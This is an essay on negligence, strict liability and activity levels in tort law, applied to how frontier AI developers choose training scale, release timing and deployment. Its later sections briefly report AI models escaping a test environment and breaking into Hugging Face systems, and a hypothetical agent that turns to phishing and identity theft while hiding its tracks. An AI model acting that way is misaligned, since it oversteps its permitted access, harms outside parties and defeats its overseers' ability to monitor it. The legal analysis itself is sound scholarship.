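# Negligence law, activity levels and the scale of frontier AI training and deployment

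## Care, activity and what each liability rule controls

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have been harmed recover money from whoever caused the harm. Most accident cases are decided under negligence, a rule that makes injurers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Economists who study tort law distinguish how much care people take from how much of a risky activity they do. A haulage company, for example, can reduce accidents by maintaining its brakes and resting its drivers, and also by sending out fewer lorries. Economists usually find that negligence law strongly influences maintenance and rest but only weakly influences the number of lorries.

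The distinction between care and activity matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide how much care to take, including how thoroughly to test a model, how to guard it against misuse and how closely to monitor it in service. They also decide how large a model to train, how soon to release it and how widely to deploy it, which are choices about activity. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that tort law will be the main form of governance for frontier AI until there is stronger regulation that applies before harm occurs. If he is right, much depends on whether the threat of lawsuits affects the scale and speed of developers' work as well as the care they take.

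### Negligence and the Hand formula

A plaintiff in a negligence suit must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. Duty is seldom hard to establish when the harm is physical injury or property damage. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, AI developers already owe a general duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Disputes about precautions concern breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known American test for breach comes from a court case about a sunken barge.

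In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge owner was itself at fault for its attendant's absence, which would reduce what the owner could recover. In January 1944, two men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* in New York harbour. The lines gave way, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the gravity of the injury if it does (L). He held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

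Under the Hand formula, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Few judges do this calculation. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2002) describes courts as roughly weighing risk against inconvenience, guided by a sense of fairness, and reaching results that look as if they had done the calculation. Hand's opinion considers one attendant's hours on one barge, but not how many barges the owner should have had on the river.

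The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A court applying strict liability must establish the harm and its cause but need not assess the defendant's precautions. American courts apply it mostly to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky even with reasonable care and are not in common use.

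### The driver who drives carefully but too much

Early economic models of liability held the amount of activity fixed and looked only at how carefully people would act. The economist John Brown showed in 1973 that, under this assumption, strict liability and negligence do equally well, because each leads a rational injurer to take exactly the precautions that are worth their cost. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, let the amount of activity vary too and found that the two rules no longer did equally well.

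Shavell uses the example of driving. Suppose drivers find it worthwhile to meet the legal standard of care but still occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, they don't pay for those injuries. When they decide whether to drive, they consider the benefit of the trip and the effort of driving carefully, but not the small added chance of hurting someone, so they will drive even on a whim. Under strict liability, they would pay for the injuries however carefully they drove, and would stay home whenever a trip was worth less to them than the risk it created. Their care level, meaning the precautions they take on each trip, is the same under both rules, but their activity level, meaning how much they drive, is higher under negligence.

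For firms, the effect works through prices. In an example from the 2002 paper, Shavell supposes that a product costs 10 per unit to make, plus 2 to make carefully, and that each carefully made unit still causes an expected harm of 3 to strangers. Competition pushes the price to 12 under negligence, since a careful firm does not pay for the harm, and to 15 under strict liability, where the price also covers the harm. A customer who values the product at 13 therefore buys it under negligence, although supplying it costs society 15.

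All this depends on courts defining reasonable care by precautions alone. Shavell argues that they do so because they lack the information to judge activity levels as well. To set the right amount of driving, a judge would have to know what the trips were worth, and setting the right output for a firm would come close to running a planned economy. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, who worked out the market version of the theory at about the same time, added that even if courts could cap each firm's output correctly, too many firms would enter the industry.

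Shavell remarks that injurers will neglect anything that courts leave out of the negligence standard. This applies not only to miles and output but also to how much a firm spends on research into safety technology. The line between care and activity therefore depends on what courts are able and willing to examine, and scholars dispute where it runs. Garoupa and Ulen (2013) argue in *The Economics of Activity Levels in Tort Liability and Regulation* that negligence is quite capable of covering activity.

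### The model

Let z be the number of units of activity and u(z) the injurer's total gain from them, before any spending on care. Let x be spending on care per unit, p(x) the probability that a unit causes an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if it does. Each unit then costs society x in precautions and p(x)h in expected harm. The best outcome for society is the one that maximises

u(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

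Apart from a change of letters, this is the version in Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*. The problem comes apart into two steps. Whatever the level of activity, the best care level is the one that makes x + p(x)h as small as possible; call it x\*. Activity should then grow until the gain from one more unit, written u′(z), has fallen to what that unit costs society:

u′(z) = x\* + p(x\*)h.

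Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both its care and the harm it causes. Its profit is then the same quantity that society wants to maximise, so it chooses the levels of care and activity that are best for society.

Under negligence the injurer pays damages only if it spent less than x\*. Meeting the standard costs it x\* per unit. Falling short would cost it at least x\* + p(x\*)h, because no other level of care brings the sum of precautions and harm any lower. So it complies. Having complied, it faces a cost of x\* per unit and nothing else, and it expands until

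u′(z) = x\*.

Its calculation no longer includes the residual harm, p(x\*)h, which is the expected harm per unit of activity that remains after reasonable care. From here on, r denotes this residual harm.

In the model, courts observe care accurately, every victim sues and collects, litigation costs nothing, and the injurer can pay whatever it owes. Harm also rises in proportion to activity, but Shavell notes that he assumes this for convenience and that the qualitative result holds without it. The assumption about ability to pay matters more, because strict liability can restrain only an injurer that expects to pay.

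### A worked example

A hypothetical frontier developer deploys a model in equal units, such as large blocks of access that each last a year. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The z-th unit is worth 100 − 10z to the developer, because successive units go to users who need them less. (If units are finely divisible, the total gain from z units is 100z − 5z².) Reasonable care costs 10 per unit and cuts expected harm per unit from 40 to a residual 20. It easily passes the Hand formula, because the harm it prevents is twice its cost.

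| Rule | Care | Units deployed | Developer's profit | Expected harm | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 10 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Negligence | Reasonable | 9 | 405 | 180 | 225 |
| Strict liability | Reasonable | 7 | 245, after damages | 140 | 245 |

With no liability, the developer spends nothing on care and deploys until the value of a further unit, 100 − 10z, falls to zero at z = 10. Under negligence, it spends 10 per unit on care and stops at nine units, where a further unit is worth 10. Under strict liability, it pays 10 per unit for care and 20 per unit in expected damages, so it stops at seven units, where a further unit is worth 30.

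In this example, moving from no liability to negligence raises welfare by 125, and moving from negligence to strict liability adds another 20. Negligence also reduces deployment slightly, from ten units to nine, because paying for care makes each unit less profitable. But it does not make the developer respond to residual harm. If r were 60 instead of 20, the developer would still deploy nine units.

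The choice of rule also redistributes far more money than it adds to the total. The developer is 160 better off under negligence than under strict liability, while society as a whole is 20 worse off. Most of the developer's advantage comes from harm that strangers bear without compensation, so a developer's resistance to strict liability is poor evidence of how much the choice matters for efficiency. The example favours strict liability in one respect, because it counts the developer's own gain as the whole gain from deployment. If other people benefit in ways the developer cannot charge for, seven units may be too few.

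### What it costs to ignore activity

The gap of 20 between the two rules follows from a general formula. Suppose that the gain from a further unit falls by k with each unit added. An injurer that ignores residual harm keeps going until that gain has dropped by a further r, which takes r/k extra units. At the right stopping point a further unit is worth exactly what it costs society, so going slightly past it loses almost nothing. By the time the injurer actually stops, a further unit loses the full r. In between, the loss per unit climbs in a straight line, and the total is the area of a triangle with base r/k and height r:

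loss = ½ × (r/k) × r = r²/(2k).

In the example, r is 20 and k is 10, so the developer deploys two units too many and the loss is 400/20 = 20.

Because r enters as a square, the loss is negligible for most things people do and very large for a few. With a residual harm of 2, the developer's excess would reduce welfare by 0.2 out of a possible 387, too little to justify redesigning the law. Shavell suspects that most everyday activities, such as mowing a lawn or playing catch, are of this sort, and contrasts them with blasting and walking a vicious breed of dog. If residual harm is instead 60, and care is still worth taking because it lowers the harm from 80, the best scale is three units, for a welfare of 45. Under negligence, the developer chooses nine units and welfare is −135. In this example, forbidding the deployment outright is better for society than leaving it to negligence once r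 passes 45. Once r passes 90, even the first unit does more harm than good, so the best scale is zero. The triangle then no longer measures the loss, which grows by nine for every further unit of r.

Raising the slope k, by contrast, reduces both the excess activity and the loss. When k is low, extra units are nearly as valuable as earlier ones, so an injurer that ignores residual harm goes far past the efficient level. With r at 20, lowering k from 10 to 2 increases the excess from two units to ten and the loss from 20 to 100. Raising k to 100 reduces the excess to 0.2 units and the loss to 2. When k is high, people would do about the same amount of the activity at any price, so charging them for the harm mainly changes who pays.

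The formula should include only residual harm, which is the harm that remains after reasonable care, not all the harm an activity now causes. Someone who used 40 in the example, the harm without precautions, would put the loss at 80, four times too high, and would blame the scale of deployment for damage that ordinary negligence law could have prevented. A sign of this mistake is that each accident people cite could have been avoided by a cheap precaution that somebody skipped.

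Nobody has reliable estimates of r or k for frontier AI, but the formula still shows what the case for negligence depends on. Anyone who thinks a negligence rule is enough has to believe either that well-run deployment leaves little expected harm or that developers would deploy about as much even if they had to pay for that harm.

Courts can recover a little of the loss by requiring more care than the Hand formula does. Shavell shows that when courts cannot control activity directly, the best standard of care is usually somewhat higher than x\*, because costly precautions make the activity itself less attractive. Suppose a further precaution costs 12 per unit and cuts the developer's residual harm from 20 to 10. If courts required it even though it fails the Hand formula, the developer would comply, because paying 22 per unit for care is cheaper than paying 30 for care and damages. It would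 then deploy 7.8 units instead of nine, and welfare would rise from 225 to 226.2. The gain is small because the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents.

### Customers and strangers

So far the victims have been strangers to the injurer. If they are customers who understand the risk, the market can limit the injurer's activity in a way that negligence law does not. Shavell analysed both cases in 1980. Suppose the whole residual harm of 20 per unit falls on the developer's own customers, and they know it. They will pay 20 less for each unit, so the z-th unit is worth 80 − 10z to the developer. Under negligence the developer then stops at seven units, as it would under strict liability.

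This depends on how accurately customers judge the risk. If they put it at 10 when it is 20, the developer sells eight units, and if they put it at 30, it sells six. Either way society loses 5, which is what the formula gives if r is the size of the customers' error rather than the harm. Shavell uses restaurants and food poisoning to show what customers must know under each rule. With no liability, diners must be able to tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, or no restaurant can charge extra for being clean. Under negligence, restaurants keep their kitchens clean to avoid liability, so diners need to know only the average risk that remains. Under strict liability, diners' beliefs do not matter, because the price already includes the harm and they expect compensation. The exception is harm that money cannot make good, since a diner who underestimates the risk of dying will eat out too often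 under any rule.

Shavell judges that commercial buyers often know the risks fairly well, because they buy repeatedly and in quantity, while ordinary consumers of complicated products often do not. A bank that buys access to a model and loses money on its errors is close to these informed buyers, and negligence may work well enough there. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal using the same model has bought nothing from the developer, so no price between them reflects the danger. Negligence is weakest for harms like the hospital's and for harms to users who do not understand the risks.

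### When victims also choose how much to do

Pedestrians choose how far to walk, and walking farther exposes them to more accidents. Strict liability usually comes with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing, so victims take care. But careful victims expect full compensation, so they ignore the added risk of accidents when deciding how far to walk, much as careful drivers ignore the risk from extra driving under a negligence rule.

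In one of Shavell's examples, injurers and victims each decide whether to take part in an activity. If both do, injurers should spend 3 on care and victims 2, which leaves an expected harm of 6 and a total cost of 11. If only one side takes part, no accident can happen. Suppose injurers gain 35 from taking part and victims gain 8. Victims should then stay away, because the net gain is 35 with injurers alone and 32 with both. Under strict liability with the defence of contributory negligence, victims take part anyway, because they compare their gain of 8 with only the 2 they spend on care. If injurers instead gain 8 and victims 25, injurers should stay away, but under negligence they take part because they compare their gain of 8 with only the 3 they spend on care.

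Shavell proves that no liability rule that depends only on losses and on each side's care leads both injurer and victim to choose the right activity level. Let l be the expected harm when one unit of the injurer's activity meets one unit of the victim's and both take proper care. Let q be the part of l that the rule makes the injurer pay, which leaves l − q with the victim. The injurer chooses the right activity level only if it bears the whole harm, so q must equal l. The same is true of the victim, so q must also be zero. When l is positive, q cannot equal both, because a damages award only moves the loss from one party to the other.

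A liability rule can make both parties to an accident face its full cost by having them pay damages to someone other than the victim. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of two self-driving cars that collide, costing their owners $25,000 each, for a total social cost of $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability each owner pays the other, so each ends up $25,000 worse off and has the same incentives as if there were no liability. If each owner instead pays the damages to the state and bears their own loss, each faces the full $50,000 and has reason to travel less and buy a safer car. The drawback is that victims get no compensation from the injurer. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, look for a compromise within tort law. They find that when both parties have taken care, splitting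 the remaining loss between them can do better than placing it all on one, particularly when the two are similarly placed to avoid the risk.

The choice between the ordinary rules depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. Shavell observes that the older areas of strict liability, such as the keeping of wild animals, tend to involve an unusual and dangerous activity and victims who are merely going about their lives. Much of the harm that people fear from frontier AI fits this pattern. A household that loses its water supply because someone used a model to help attack the utility was not doing anything that society would want less of. But a company that hands its own operations to an AI system would have less reason to go slowly if the developer had to cover every loss the company suffered from the system's mistakes.

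## Sorting a frontier developer's decisions into care and activity

How far negligence law restrains a frontier developer depends on which of its decisions concern care and which concern activity. The two are harder to separate for a developer than for a driver. A model's release date, for example, affects both, because releasing in March instead of June adds three months of public use and removes three months of testing.

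### Why one decision can fit both labels

The economist Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, argues that every precaution fits the traditional definitions of both care and activity level. His example is a man who can cycle home from work along a long, safe cycle track or a shorter, more dangerous highway. If he takes the highway less often, he does less of a risky activity, and he also takes a precaution that lengthens his trip home. A railway that runs fewer trains between two cities also reduces a risky activity and takes a precaution.

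Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, had already noticed that care and activity overlap when an activity has a close substitute, as cycling is for driving. In Dari Mattiacci's summary, Gilles also showed that American courts regulate activity more than economists had recognised. Courts often use general rules about when, where and how much people may do something, because weighing each case separately would take too much information. Ramakrishnan draws on Gilles to argue that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can count as either too much release or careless release, and finds the second description more natural.

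Dari Mattiacci proposes defining care as the precautions that the negligence test includes, and activity as those it leaves out. Checking a precaution costs courts and litigants money, so he argues that the test should omit precautions that are expensive to verify and do little to reduce harm. On this view, the line between care and activity moves when evidence becomes cheaper. Shavell (2018) gives the example of texting while driving, which most people would call careless but which negligence may fail to deter because drivers expect that nobody could prove it. Reliable phone records would bring texting within the test. Similarly, an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what people ask of it, and a court can later examine how the developer dealt with suspicious requests. The developer has no such record for copies that people download and run themselves.

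The definition is less helpful for prediction, because if activity means whatever courts leave out, negligence fails to control activity by definition, whatever the facts about AI. A more practical test is whether someone can name a step that would have reduced the risk while letting the developer do about as much as before. Taking such a step is a matter of care. If the only way to reduce the risk was to do less, the decision concerns activity. The table applies this test to eight decisions, roughly in the order a developer makes them.

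| Decision | Care | Activity | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | Screening the data; protecting the model from theft | Computing power used; number of runs | Training a smaller model because dangerous abilities come with size |
| Capability enhancement | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Amount of further training; range of skills and tools added | Leaving out one dangerous skill |
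| Pre-release testing | Thorough tests; secure test systems; acting on warnings | Number of tests that exercise dangerous abilities | Testing with safeguards switched off |
| Release date | Finishing planned tests and fixing the faults found | Time in service; number of releases a year | Waiting so that outsiders can prepare |
| Staged access or open weights | Identity checks; monitoring; power to withdraw access | Number of people with access | Publishing the weights at all |
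| Internal deployment | Limits on what models can reach; review of their work | Amount of work given to models | Using models to speed up the building of stronger ones |
| Number of users | Age checks; closing abusive accounts | People served and requests answered | Excluding a group at high risk |
| Number and autonomy of agents | Permissions; human approval of risky actions | Agents running and hours worked | How long an agent may work unsupervised |

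### How much developers are doing, and how fast

The usual measure of a training run is the computing power it uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

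Size in this sense is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses reinforcement learning, the later trial-and-error stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A court or regulator that wanted to limit "scale" would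 have to specify which of these quantities it meant.

Spending covers both training and use. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year. These sums understate the growth in activity, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year.

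Capability enhancement has no comparable single measure. It includes reinforcement learning, connecting a model to outside tools and giving it more computing power to work through each request. Ramakrishnan's account of the process shows that the same techniques can serve care or activity. For example, further training can teach a model to refuse questions about weapons or to write better software. Leaving hacking exercises out of training looks like a precaution that a plaintiff could name, but it might not prevent much harm, since models also become better at hacking as their general abilities improve.

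The interval between public releases, though the obvious measure of release activity, misses models that a developer keeps internal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 November, about five months later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. 机器之心 describes three internal Anthropic models, dated August, September and November, that the company had still not released in early December, so new models were arriving inside the company every month or two.

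How a developer releases a model affects both how many people can use it and how well the developer can protect them. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, lets anyone copy the model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Because controlled access offers most users a close substitute, the choice looks like one of care. But open weights also let independent researchers study a model in ways that controlled access does not, so withholding them means losing some safety research.

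Internal deployment is the hardest activity for outsiders to measure. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much Anthropic's own use of AI was speeding up its research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On Dari Mattiacci's definition, much of internal deployment may therefore count as activity for now, because outsiders cannot check it. If a plaintiff obtained a court order for documents, part of it could count as care instead.

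AI use and the capacity to run agents are also growing rapidly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The number of agents is plainly a matter of activity, but their autonomy is closer to care, because a developer can make an agent stop for approval before a risky step without running fewer agents.

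### Scale and pace

Pace is easier than scale to bring within a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan describes a wrongful-death suit in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly. The plaintiffs can point to the rest of the planned testing as the care they say OpenAI failed to take.

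A delay can prevent harm by giving somebody time to find and fix a fault, whereas a limit on use prevents harm only by preventing use. A plaintiff who argued that OpenAI should have served half as many people could not point to a fault that the limit would have helped fix. The service would have been just as dangerous for each person who used it, and the person harmed might still have been one of those users.

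Even so, a delay works partly by reducing activity. In the base example, a developer under negligence deploys nine units, earns 405 a year and causes expected harm of 180. Suppose it postpones the launch by a month for more testing, and a newer model will replace this one at the end of the year regardless. The delay costs about 34 in lost profit. It prevents 15 of harm because the model is in service for one month less. If the testing also leads to repairs that cut harm over the other eleven months by 15%, they prevent about another 25. The total benefit of 40 exceeds the cost. But a court that counted only the repairs would compare 25 with 34 and decide that the developer had no need to wait.

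A developer can delay a model's wider release to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, as well as to test the model. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. This kind of head start is a precaution in the ordinary sense, but how much it helps depends on what other people do with the time.

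A limit on scale can also be a delay. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. If a developer ignored such a limit, someone could later say exactly what it had failed to do. But if monitoring never reached the milestone, the delay would become a permanent limit.

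### When scale changes the risk of each unit

The discussion so far has assumed that each unit of activity carries the same risk, so the right precautions do not depend on the number of units. In *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability, and Bilateral Care*, Daughety and Reinganum (2013) study products for which this assumption fails because expected harm rises faster than consumption. Their examples include fish containing mercury, online tracking that erodes privacy, and painkillers, whose side effects become more likely and more severe as the dose rises. They describe care and output in these cases as "entangled", meaning that the best level of each depends on the level of the other.

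In a variation on the base example, how much care is reasonable depends on scale. Suppose ordinary care still costs 10 per unit, but total expected harm with that care is 6z² instead of 20z. Extra safeguards cost a further 10 per unit and halve the harm. At three units, they would cost 30 and prevent 27 in expected harm, so the Hand formula does not require them. At four units, they would cost 40 and prevent 48, so it does.

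| Outcome | Extra safeguards | Units deployed | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Yes | 5 | 200 |
| Negligence, with a standard that rises with scale | Yes | 8 | 128 |
| Negligence, with the standard that suited three units | No | 9 | −81 |

In the last row, a large deployment is held to the standard of care for a small one. The developer does everything that was reasonable when it had a few customers, but society would be better off if it deployed nothing. Raising the standard removes most of the damage, though the developer still deploys three units too many.

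A standard that rises with scale can also discourage growth. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* examines how parties may limit their activity for strategic reasons. Suppose the extra safeguards in the example cost 20 per unit instead of 10. The Hand formula then requires them only above about 6.7 units. The developer would stop there and earn 378, because expanding to seven units with the safeguards would earn only 245. Negligence would then restrain activity, but the stopping point would depend on where the duty begins, not on what level is best for society.

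Daughety and Reinganum argue that when harm is proportional to output, courts can regulate safety and another body can regulate the size of the market without consulting each other. When harm is cumulative, the right safety standard depends on the size of the market. They also find that negligence becomes unstable, because a firm may deliberately fall below the standard to make itself strictly liable. That result applies less readily to much of the harm people fear from AI, because it depends on the victims being customers, who pay less for a riskier product.

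Larger training runs can also raise the risk of each unit by giving a model abilities that its predecessors lacked. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, it reported that one of its models had reached that point. Each unit of access to such a model carries more risk, even if the number of users stays the same, and safeguards that were too expensive for the older model may be reasonable for the new one. The decision about size therefore helps to determine how much care everyone will later need to take. The developer has to choose the size without full information, because users sometimes discover how to draw out a model's abilities only after release.

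### Risk before any release

A developer's activity can harm strangers even before it releases the model involved. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of this behaviour to a research model that it used only internally. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with its public models. A measure of activity based on releases or customers would not count the use of that research model.

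The incident also makes testing harder to classify in the table. More testing before release normally means more care. But testing for dangerous abilities is also a dangerous activity, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the full extent of the models' abilities. If OpenAI responded by testing less, it would reduce the risk from the tests but leave the public more exposed to faults that the tests might have found.

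Much of what went wrong still looks like a lack of care. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in the weeks before the breach OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the breach. Better isolation and closer monitoring would have let OpenAI run the same tests at less risk, so they count as care. Whether OpenAI should have built such a capable model, or set it to work on hacking at all, is a question about activity.

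### Choosing the label to fit the conclusion

People who already favor a liability rule are tempted to classify a developer's decisions to suit it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, treats an otherwise careful developer's decision to go ahead with a dangerous AI system as outside the reach of negligence. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, calls the same decision a matter of care. Both may be partly right, because the developer could have taken some precautions without serving fewer people, but could have avoided some of the risk only by making the release smaller.

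Porcaro uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability because it carries risks that no amount of care can remove. Yet he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which makes the breach weak evidence of the risk that remains after reasonable care. It would be the opposite mistake to conclude from a neglected precaution that none of the harm came from the scale of the developer's operations.

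One sign of this error is that someone relabels a decision to suit the argument. A developer might call a slow, staged release a safety measure when it wants credit for caution, then call a fast release a purely commercial decision about how much to sell. Another sign is that the new label changes the result of a calculation without changing what anyone would do. In the base example, someone could call the eighth and ninth units careless and conclude that negligence now yields the best possible welfare of 245 instead of 225. But the developer would still deploy nine units unless a court could say what was careless about the last two.

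## Asking whether a court could call the scale itself negligent

In the base example, the developer takes reasonable care but deploys two units too many. A negligence rule could prevent the excess deployment only if a court were willing to find fault with the extra units, or with deploying the model at all. Legal scholars disagree about whether any court would.

### What Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about

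The sceptical view draws on ordinary accident cases. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) similarly expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, rather than whether it was reasonable to build such a system when so little was known about controlling it.

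Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent turns to phishing and identity theft as the easiest way, and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on harms from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent.

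Ramakrishnan largely accepts this account of driving. He imagines a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier, and doubts that any judge would let a jury call the detour negligent. But he thinks judges excuse the driver because social norms permit ordinary driving, including trips that are hard to justify on reflection. No such norm permits a company to release a system that it knows it cannot make safe. Jurors also do not hear about the economists' distinction. Under California's standard instruction, they consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation, and such a person might not have released the model. A developer that told jurors it had no way to reduce the danger would be admitting that it released the model anyway, which Ramakrishnan thinks would invite punitive damages.

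He also reports finding no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. But the early suits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves, and the plaintiffs can name plenty of safeguards that might have helped. Defendants respond to the accusations made against them, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if nobody could name a safeguard.

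Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of example. Jurors can easily imagine a careful company refusing to release a model it does not understand, but it is much harder to imagine them deciding that a careful company would have stopped at seven million customers instead of nine million. Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive about refusing to release a model, but the authorities he cites also need to be read with the number of customers in mind.

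### The diet drug that nobody should have taken

His best authority is a case about an appetite suppressant called Redux. Catherine Lance took it for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Redux in 1996, with a prominent warning about this disease. Lance's mother claimed that the manufacturer, Wyeth, was negligent to sell the drug at all, because it was too dangerous for anyone to use. She did not challenge the warning. Wyeth replied that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or inadequate warnings, and that juries did not know enough to judge what a drug was worth.

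Writing for a majority of Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in *Lance v. Wyeth*, Saylor (2014) rejected Wyeth's argument. He agreed with Lance's mother that a manufacturer's duty of care runs along a continuum, from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the product off the market or never selling it. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Saylor did not always require a plaintiff to describe a safer version of the product, and suggested that a plaintiff might instead point to other treatments that patients could have had.

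The precaution that Wyeth allegedly failed to take was to stop selling Redux, which is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks negligence can never apply to the decision to go ahead with an activity. Saylor also expected the company to justify any exemption. Wyeth had warned that liability would discourage new drugs but offered no evidence of how much, and Saylor thought the legislature was better equipped to weigh such arguments. An AI developer that asked a Pennsylvania court for similar protection could expect a similar answer.

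But few AI models would fail the test that Saylor set. A drug passes if it is worth its risks for at least one class of patients, and a general-purpose model has many classes of user. He acknowledged that the claim would be harder to make against a drug that was still approved and prescribed. Wyeth had withdrawn Redux in September 1997, but he wrote that even the withdrawal did not prove the company had known of the danger earlier. Developers retire models quickly, but often because they have better ones, so a retirement would be even weaker evidence that the developer had known of a danger.

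A drug also differs from a model in who bears the risk. The patient who takes Redux gets the benefit and bears the risk, so a court can ask whether a sensible doctor would prescribe it. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the court would have to compare the hospital's loss with the model's value to everyone else. Shavell thinks courts lack this information about the value of an activity.

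*Lance* is also a limited precedent in other ways. The court decided only that the claim could go forward, assuming the mother's version of the facts was true, and two justices dissented. Nobody asked how many patients Wyeth should have supplied. In the base example, a model would be too harmful for anyone only if its most valuable use did more harm than good, which requires a residual harm above 90 per unit. With residual harm at 20, a suit like the one against Wyeth would not affect the two extra units.

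### A cricket ground and two Restatements

Ramakrishnan also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside her house. Lord Reid wrote in the House of Lords that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He would also have ignored the difficulty of taking precautions, which makes his standard stricter than the Hand formula. But the cricket club won, because balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years and the judges thought the risk too small for a reasonable club to worry about. Lord Reid therefore did not have to decide a case in which the risk was substantial. He was also talking about one particular ground, and a club that has to leave it can play somewhere else.

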